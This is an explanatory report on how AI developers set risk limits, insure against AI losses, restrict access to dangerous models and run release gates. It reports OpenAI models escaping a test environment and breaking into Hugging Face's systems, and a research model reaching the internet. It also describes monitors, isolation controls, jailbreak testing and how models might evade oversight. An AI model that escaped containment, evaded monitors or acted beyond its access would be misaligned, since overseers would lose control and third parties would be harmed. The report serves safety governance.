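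OpenAI uses a precautionary rule as its margin rather than a number. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it did this again on 7 August 2026, when early tests could not exclude the Critical level for Astra. The company moved to stricter controls, including isolated test environments, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet them. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The margin meant that the stricter controls took effect while the evidence was still incomplete. However, it covers only uncertainty about what a model can do, and OpenAI has not published a comparable allowance for safeguards that work less well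 than expected.

OpenAI's tiers also show how quickly a model can reach the highest tier defined in advance. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the third closely matches the Critical threshold that Astra met in September. The Code requires the framework to include a tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI needs to add a fourth. For harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort an election, OpenAI lists no tiers and describes its approach as exploratory. The published document is a summary, so the company may have given regulators more detail.

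### Adding several risks together

A company that judges each risk separately can accept more risk in total than it intended. If it accepts four independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴). To keep the total to 1%, it has to limit each risk to about 0.25%. If 12 companies each accept four independent risks at the 1% level, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 38%, although every company has kept to its limit. No company acting alone can set a limit on that combined risk.

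Risks from one model are rarely independent. If a single trick defeated the safeguards for both biology and cybersecurity, the company would face two dangers at once. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work unaided for long periods might evade the company's monitoring and isolation, making every other risk harder to track and mitigate. A committee that approved each area on its own evidence could miss these connections. The Code requires companies to judge the overall risk, which addresses the problem in principle, but severity classes and capability tiers have no common unit for adding them up.

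### Judging risk against rival models

Some criteria measure only marginal risk, the risk that a release would add to what already exists. If people can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding another one protects few people and deprives other customers of its benefits. OpenAI may therefore lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, though this requires little if the rival has almost none.

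Meta's framework uses a criterion that depends on what other models can do. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's commitment to stop development applies only to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Once a competitor's model can enable the same scenario, Meta's model no longer meets that criterion, even if both are dangerous.

If the baseline rises with each release, the total risk can keep growing. Suppose every company may add up to 10% to the existing risk, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. After ten releases that each add the full 10%, the risk is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰), even though every release met the criterion. A fixed baseline avoids this. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, so newer chatbots do not make the High threshold harder to reach.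 But when OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models, so the baseline for that decision can still rise.

### How the published frameworks score

Most safety frameworks contain some kind of limit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a shared feature. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks to find out how much they commit companies to. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100%. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One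 researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
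| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

The right-hand column covers tolerances, thresholds and the reasons for them. A company that copied the best existing answer to every question in this group would reach only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can adopt governance practices from older industries, but that some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. Companies could improve on other points immediately, for instance by defining terms such as "meaningful uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker. On the promise to stop if safeguards fall short, no company scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less.

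The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. A careful company with a short framework would score badly, and a company could score well and then break its promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's testing. Companies also get credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to be useful.

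The ranking depends on these choices. Another assessment that Stelling and colleagues cite gives Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%. SaferAI also designed the standard it scored the companies against, and it helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

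## When can an AI risk be transferred or avoided?

If an organisation can't reduce a risk enough to meet its acceptance criterion, it may still be able to pass on the cost or give up the product or feature that creates the risk. In 2026, insurers made it harder to pass on AI losses. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models shows how much risk can remain after a developer decides against a general release.

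### Insurance, indemnities and terms of use

An insurer takes a premium and pays part of a company's later losses. A supplier that gives an indemnity promises to pay certain claims against its customer. But suppliers' terms of use often leave losses with the customer.

Contracts for AI models usually combine an indemnity with a limit on liability. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes these contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google indemnify customers. The developer might therefore pay the whole claim if the retailer's assistant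 copied a rival's catalogue, but the retailer could recover at most a year's fees if the assistant disclosed customers' addresses.

Contract terms also don't help people who never signed the contract. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million in computing for community defences. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

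### One claim, from deductible to cap

Suppose the retailer's assistant causes the large disclosure from the earlier example, which had a 4% chance each year and would cost the retailer £2 million. That consists of £1.4 million in compensation to customers and £600,000 for lawyers and investigators. Under its insurance policy, the retailer pays the first £100,000 of any loss (the deductible), and the insurer then pays up to a cap of £1 million. The assistant's supplier owes the retailer a year's fees, £60,000. The total harm to customers is £3 million, which is more than their compensation because many never claim and the law does not compensate every harm.

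| Who bears it | Amount |
|---|---|
| Retailer, under the deductible | £100,000 |
| Insurer | £1,000,000 |
| Supplier | £60,000 |
| Retailer, above the cap | £840,000 |
| **Total cost of the claim** | **£2,000,000** |
| Customers, as harm without compensation | £1,600,000 |

The retailer still loses £940,000, and the customers bear more than that. On average, the policy doesn't save the retailer money, because the insurer expects to pay £40,000 a year (4% × £1 million) and has to charge more than that to cover its costs. The retailer buys the policy to protect itself from a sudden loss that might ruin it.

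Insurance can help injured customers if the retailer would otherwise run out of money. If the retailer had only £500,000, the customers and lawyers would have £560,000 to share without the policy and £1.56 million with it. But the policy does not change the 4% chance of a disclosure.

The policy may even make a disclosure more likely. Suppose delaying the launch to fix the fault would cost £50,000. Without insurance or a payment from the supplier, the retailer faces an expected loss of £80,000 in the first year, so it would pay for the fix. With both, its expected loss is £37,600 (4% × £940,000). If the premium is the same either way, launching with the fault is cheaper than fixing it. Economists call this weakening of the incentive to take care "moral hazard".

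### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Most business insurance policies have no wording on AI, and insurers call any protection these policies give against AI losses "silent" cover. The law firm Jones Day (2026) advised policyholders in April that cyber or property insurance might pay if, for example, an AI failure on a logistics platform disrupted a supply chain. A company relying on silent cover may not know whether it is protected until it makes a claim. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI and that this could lead to disputes.

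Other insurers are removing the cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States and is unrelated to the standards body ISO, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out what each one removes:

- One removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from general liability cover.
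- A narrower version removes only personal and advertising injury.
- Another removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and finished work.

More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. Approved insurers don't have to use their exclusions, and AIG, for example, had no plans to do so. But *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, with no replacement product from state-licensed ("admitted") insurers.

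The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so CSIS warns that a company could lose its cover just because a claimant mentioned AI. If such an exclusion applied to the retailer's claim, the retailer would have to bear the £1 million that its insurer would otherwise pay, bringing its total loss to £1.94 million.

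CSIS also reproduces a table by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A company usually needs only one policy to cover a given loss, so this doesn't mean that four-fifths of AI risks are uninsurable, but none of the eight policy types covers some of the risks.

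### New policies for AI

A few insurers now sell policies written for AI. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system performs worse. Armilla AI covers underperformance, false output and regulatory violations up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers up to $50 million if the customer's AI agent meets AIUC's safety standard and an outside evaluator checks it every quarter. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber insurance in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so a company that uses a service such as ChatGPT cannot get this cover, even though it may know less about the model's faults than the developer does.

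The largest developers need much more cover than any of these policies provide. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. One person familiar with the policy said the figure was significantly lower, and everyone interviewed agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses. Anthropic's copyright settlement was $1.5 billion, five times the $300 million figure.

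Both companies have considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. CSIS reports that they have also explored "captives", insurance subsidiaries that a company owns and funds. A captive can set money aside for a claim and buy cover from other insurers, but any loss it keeps still falls on the company's owners, so the company has accepted that part of the risk rather than transferred it.

### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

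An insurer can cover many companies with modest reserves if their losses are independent. Suppose it insures 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects ten claims, costing $10 million, and reserves of $20 million would fall short in fewer than one year in 500.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault in it that would harm them all at once. If the chance of the fault is 1% a year, the expected annual cost is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. Selling more such policies increases that bill instead of spreading the risk.

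Real losses would fall between these cases, because companies use different models for different purposes. The insurer also has to estimate the 1%, but insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, according to Econofact, an economic policy publication. Past losses range from the C$812 that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's false information to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

Governments have stepped in when private insurers would not carry comparable risks alone, as the United States did for nuclear power in 1957. CSIS cites a proposal from AIUC and others for a similar arrangement for AI. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses from a catastrophe, an industry fund would cover the next tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. Because taxpayers would bear part of the loss, developers would have less reason to prevent it unless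 their own contributions were large.

### Can insurers make AI safer?

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should reward good practice instead of excluding AI. In the retailer's case, the insurer could inspect the assistant and charge an extra £40,000 while the fault remains. Launching with the fault would then have an expected cost of £77,600 (£37,600 + £40,000), making the £50,000 repair the cheaper option again.

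Insurers have promoted safety standards in other industries. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts model safety codes that states and cities adopt. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In a 2025 study summarised by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced shallow security requirements inconsistently, and often reimbursed ransom payments.

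Insurers can reward a repair only if they can tell whether the customer has made it. AIUC's quarterly checks address this, though it is too early to know whether they reduce losses. An insurer also has little financial reason to care about harm beyond its cap. In the retailer's case, the insurer pays £1 million whether customers suffer £3 million of harm or £30 million.

CSIS proposes that governments license independent bodies to verify AI systems. The non-profit Fathom developed this idea and funded the research, so it has an interest in the proposal.

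### Four ways to avoid a risk

A developer that never builds a model avoids every risk the model would have created. If it builds the model but doesn't release it, the public cannot misuse the model through a product. However, a thief could still steal the weights, or the model could damage the developer's own systems when used internally.

Removing a feature lets customers keep the rest of the product, but it avoids the risk only if the system can no longer do what the feature allowed. Telling the retailer's assistant to keep customer records secret would not be enough, because the assistant could still read them. A developer can also release the whole model to a few trusted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

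### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's infrastructure. In testing, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, the company said it did not plan to release the model generally.

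Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos to organisations that defend important software, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. These included 11 launch partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to help them find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

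Anthropic's decision to restrict the model did not come from a rule written in advance. Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the model's system card, the company's report on its testing, states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company's assessment under that policy had found that catastrophic risks remained low. In April, Anthropic did make wider release conditional on progress on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. But it named no score or test by which outsiders could tell when the safeguards were good enough.

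### Is limited access avoidance or mitigation?

Whether a risk can be avoided depends on which risk the company means. Anthropic avoided the risk that any member of the public could buy access to Mythos Preview and use it for an attack. It only mitigated the risk that someone at a partner organisation would misuse the model, or that an attacker would steal a partner's login.

That mitigation weakens as the group grows. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker in, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and about 18% with 200. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the initial 50 or so, and required each to meet its security standards before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)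 relays a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

In a risk register, Anthropic would therefore need separate entries for misuse by the public, misuse by partners and harm inside the company.

### What made a wider release acceptable?

Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the June expansion, that it had "yet to develop" the highly robust safeguards that a general release required. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough. Without a published criterion, outsiders cannot tell whether the company finished its testing in that week or had worded the earlier announcement cautiously.

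Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the safeguards against cyberattacks. A program monitors the model's internal activity and flags suspicious conversations, and a separate AI model then helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that was already public. If the safeguards work, an attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 already offered, so Anthropic was relying partly on the marginal-risk argument.

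Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 on ExploitBench, nearly twice Opus 4.8's 5.56. The benchmark awards up to 16 points for progress in exploiting a software flaw. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at it. This is strong evidence that the safeguards recognise hacking tasks, but the benchmark doesn't test how well an attacker could disguise a request.

Anthropic tested disguised requests separately. Participants in a programme that pays outsiders to find faults spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such methods completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that they can be caught. It therefore keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, which gives investigators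 a record but means business customers lose some privacy.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, but the model had performed so strongly that the company also added cyber safeguards beyond what its written tiers called for. As the terms are used here, releasing Fable 5 was mitigation, because the weights still contained the dangerous abilities. Anthropic continued to restrict Mythos 5, without its cyber safeguards, to vetted partners. Both models later became available again after the US government used export controls to restrict them.

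### The cost of withheld benefits

By June, the first partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, but only about 200 organisations had them. The others were left with flaws that a partner could have found. However, Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so wider access would not have made software proportionally safer.

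Waiting would also have protected people only temporarily, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A restriction is most useful if defenders repair their software during that period, but defenders without access had a weaker tool for making those repairs.

Anthropic also gained influence by choosing who could use the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying for access, and selective access lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell freely. An outside body could choose the recipients instead, and Anthropic suggested that a third party might eventually run such work.

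Fable 5's safeguards also withhold benefits. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they mainly affect particular users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic was deliberately conservative at launch and expected to divert some legitimate scientific and security work. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could lose access to the better model for most of a day's work. Anthropic's own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold.

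Anthropic has since begun to offer some of the benefit without giving customers direct access to the model. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but could not ask it to write an attack. In October, the company expanded its programme for vetted security professionals to three levels of access. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company still limits the newest Mythos model to vetted organisations. The scanning service leaves some risk, because a customer might submit someone else's open-source code and learn where its flaws are.

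## What makes a release gate binding, and who may waive it?

Anthropic had not published a test that the safeguards for its Mythos models must pass, so it could widen access to the models whenever it judged those safeguards good enough. A hard gate limits that freedom, but how much depends on details that are easy to leave out of a policy, such as what happens when evidence is late and who may waive the gate.

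### A gate record for the refund assistant

Suppose the retailer's staff have tried the refund assistant, and the project team now wants to open it to 500 customers. The company has already limited the assistant to the logged-in customer's records. But people who buy without an account have no login, so testers found that anyone who enters such a buyer's order number can see that person's name and address. The record for this gate might read as follows.

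| Part of the gate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Version 1.8, from the staff trial to 500 customers |
| Blocking condition | The retailer knows of no way to make the assistant show one customer's records to another |
| Evidence required | 3,000 attempts to extract records, by testers outside the project team, with no disclosure; a complete review of database permissions |
| Evidence received | 3,000 attempts with two disclosures; permissions review complete |
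| Open finding | Severe: an order number alone opens the record of a buyer without an account |
| Default | The gate stays closed if evidence is missing, late or from another version |
| Who decides | The head of data security |
| Appeal | To the chief risk officer, on whether the finding is correct; the gate stays closed meanwhile |
| Waiver | Only from the chief executive, in writing, for at most 200 customers and 14 days, with a copy to the board's audit committee |
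| Decision | Closed on 9 March; no appeal and no waiver |
| Ways to open the gate | Block access to orders without an account, or require a code sent to the buyer's email address; then repeat all 3,000 attempts |

The evidence requirement is there because the blocking condition covers only what the retailer knows. Without it, the team could meet the condition by not looking. The number of attempts comes from a short calculation. If each attempt has a probability *p* of causing a disclosure, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

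*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

so 3,000 attempts without a disclosure would rule out a rate above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, while 300 would rule out only a rate above 1%. The testers repeat all the attempts after a repair because the new code might open a different gap.

If the gate stays closed by default when a report is late, the project team has a reason to get the report finished. If the gate opened instead, the team would gain by giving the testers access at the last minute. To avoid a similar incentive problem, the head of data security should not report to the product manager or earn a bonus for an on-time launch.

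In an appeal, the team argues that the finding is wrong, perhaps because the testers used a staff account with wider access than any customer has. A team requesting a waiver admits that the finding is right but asks to launch anyway. If one procedure handled both, a team that just wanted to launch could present its request as a technical dispute, and the record would not show that anyone had accepted the risk.

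Waivers are also easier to get when more people can grant them alone. Suppose any one of five executives could sign, and each had a 10% chance of agreeing to an unwise request. A team that asked them one after another would succeed 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If two named executives both had to sign, the chance would be 1%, or somewhat more because colleagues who share a launch target tend to agree. The time limit on a waiver stops the chief executive's signature from becoming permanent permission. NASA, for example, waived a launch constraint on the space shuttle's booster seals flight after flight before the Challenger accident.

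### Severity classes at Microsoft

The retailer also has to decide in advance which findings are severe enough to close the gate. Microsoft has long done this for security flaws under its Security Development Lifecycle, the procedure its engineers follow when they build software. Early in a project, the team sets a "bug bar" that classifies flaws as critical, important, moderate or low. Microsoft's 2010 guide to the procedure gives the example of a bar that allows no known critical or important vulnerabilities at release, and it tells teams never to relax the bar once they have set it.

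In Microsoft's sample bar, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a server without any user action is rated critical. Disclosure of personal information, such as email addresses or card details, is usually rated important. The retailer's open finding would therefore block the release under the example rule, but a moderate flaw could wait for a later version.

A security adviser reviews the product before release. The adviser can pass it, or pass it with exceptions that the team must correct in the next version. If the adviser and the team cannot agree, the adviser cannot approve the product. The team cannot release it until they meet the requirements or take the dispute to senior executives who overrule the adviser. Executives who do this must take responsibility for the decision.

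AI developers can't copy this rule directly. Engineers can usually remove a critical flaw from software, but OpenAI's Critical level describes an ability that remains in the model after release. A gate for such a model therefore has to test the safeguards around that ability. Judging whether safeguards are good enough is harder than checking whether a known bug has been fixed, so whoever makes that judgement has more power.

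### Cooper's gates without teeth

Robert Cooper, a Canadian management researcher, developed the Stage-Gate system that many manufacturers use to take a product from idea to launch. At each gate, senior managers receive a set of documents, compare the project with written criteria, and decide to continue it, stop it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. The project must meet some of the criteria, and it earns points towards a total score on the others.

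Cooper found that many companies held gate meetings but rarely stopped a project. In his benchmarking research, only about a third of firms had tough gates throughout the process. One manager he quoted compared projects to express trains that slow down at stations but never stop before the end of the line. Some gates had become briefings at which nobody expected a decision, and some executives' favourite projects bypassed the gates. Managers also approved projects without assigning people or money to them, so too many projects continued with too few resources.

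Companies use these gates mostly to judge commercial promise, and Cooper has a business interest in companies using his system well. His findings still matter for AI because the same executives often judge both a product's prospects and its safety. Executives who have never stopped a weak product at a gate may find it difficult to stop a profitable one with a safety fault.

A gate that stops few projects is not necessarily weak. Suppose 100 projects reach a gate and it stops five. If only those five had an unmet condition, the gate stopped every project it should have, and fear of being stopped may have led the other teams to fix their faults early. If 40 had an unmet condition, the gate let 35 of them through. An organisation can tell these cases apart only if it records whether each project met the conditions on arrival, including the projects it approves.

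### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides a release decision among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, assesses the evidence. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. A model goes through these steps:

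1. OpenAI establishes whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model meant for outside users, agents that substantially advance the state of the art even if only staff will use them, and significant changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. The advisory group settles doubtful cases.
2. Staff run automated tests and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper tests.
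3. If the model needs new safeguards, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that these work, the residual risk and any limitations of the information.
4. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release.
5. The chief executive or the designated person decides whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk.
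6. The board committee can review the decision and require reports from the company's leaders. The board can reverse the decision.

Staff can start on safeguards before there is a formal finding. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and expanded its testing as its models approached the High level in biology.

The later Frontier Governance Framework clearly bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds the acceptable level until further measures have reduced that risk enough. When OpenAI finds the risk acceptable, it records why and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a justification for Astra might depend on no one finding a reliable way round its cyber safeguards. Recording this beforehand gives staff a reason to reopen the decision if someone does.

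### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI?

The advisory group cannot block a release. The chief executive can reject its recommendation or decide without its participation, and the Preparedness Framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The group's review is advisory because a release could go ahead even if the reviewers did nothing.

The chief executive also doesn't need a waiver to disagree with the group. The framework blocks a High model unless its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the chief executive makes the final decision on whether they do. A chief executive who thinks the group is too cautious can therefore decide that the condition is met. In the retailer's system, the equivalent decision would require a waiver in which the signer acknowledged that the condition was not met.

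OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms. Members who want to stay may hesitate to oppose a launch, though the framework gives them no formal reason to. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same decision process, so the people who apply the condition can also change it, subject to the board.

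One argument for this arrangement is that it makes one person clearly accountable for the residual risk, which can be harder to do with a committee. The rule against filibustering also lets the chief executive stop a release without waiting for a meeting. And a group that could block launches but wasn't accountable for delays might withhold useful products over small risks. Microsoft's procedure addresses most of these concerns while keeping the release on hold until an executive overrules the adviser.

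The board is the main check on the chief executive. OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent and gave it, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Zico Kolter, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the independent committee's first chair. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee also meets regularly with the safety and security teams, so it does not have to rely only on the people whose decisions it reviews.

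The board needs to use this power before launch if it can. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded or undo an attack that has already happened.

All these bodies depend on the staff who test the models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

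### Reviews before internal use and public release

A gate at public launch cannot prevent harm that a model causes before then. The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI was not monitoring that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Precautions that apply only to models already thought to be dangerous give no protection when a developer underestimates a model.

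OpenAI responded in August by requiring a new kind of monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin estimates that they use about 20% extra computing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

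| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated computing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for real work outside the isolated environments | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone during research, because a model in training may not have finished its safety training.

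OpenAI's first review comes before staff use the model in their daily work. Once they do, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so a fault could damage the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. 日本時事新聞 describes tests of whether the model gets around security restrictions, and tests that replay records of past programming work to see how the model tends to behave. OpenAI also examines how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model that writes its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that does not. The filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons also have to be in place at this stage, in the same form as for the public.

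The second review comes before public release, which will expose the model to many more users, including some who will try to misuse it. OpenAI runs further tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards, and outside organisations test its most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from internal use, which provide evidence from weeks or months of real work that laboratory tests can't supply. The company has this evidence only because it has already accepted some risk to its own systems.

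The advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee, now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees them. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or hold back a release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Some controls in the research stage work without a human decision. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Now a job pauses automatically when the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. A central system, the Control Room, can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and output from frontier research models stops if the Control Room itself fails. The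 default is therefore closed, as in the retailer's gate record. The automatic pause still depends on the monitors detecting the problem, and OpenAI does not claim that its isolation is impossible to breach.

### Safety cases as evidence

Reviewers at a gate need some way to judge whether test results are enough. One way is to use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers divide a main claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, and give evidence for each.

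For the refund assistant, the main claim might be that a two-week trial with 200 customers will not expose anyone's records to another customer. The retailer could support it with two smaller claims, that the database refuses every request for someone else's record and that the assistant has no other source of customer data. The evidence for the first smaller claim might be the review of database permissions. But that claim assumes every order belongs to a login, which is false for people who buy without an account. A reviewer who saw this assumption written down could find the gap without running any tests, whereas a score from 3,000 attempts might not reflect it if no tester tried such an order.

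OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an aspiration. It expects safety cases to be harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of cases in which a model misbehaved. Because they apply to training, they could stop work on a model long before anyone considers releasing it.

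The Safeguards Reports in the Preparedness Framework already use part of this method. To show that it has guarded against malicious users, OpenAI may argue that they can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. To show that it has guarded against a misaligned model, OpenAI may argue that the model can't carry out the harm alone, that it reliably applies human values or follows instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that the computer system gives it no means to act.

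Each claim needs different evidence. To support a claim about monitoring, testers might measure how often the monitors detect harmful requests and how quickly staff respond. For a claim about isolation, OpenAI suggests "canary evaluations", which test the model against weaker versions of the security controls. The real controls will probably hold if the model can't escape the weaker ones, and if it can, the company has a warning before the real controls fail.

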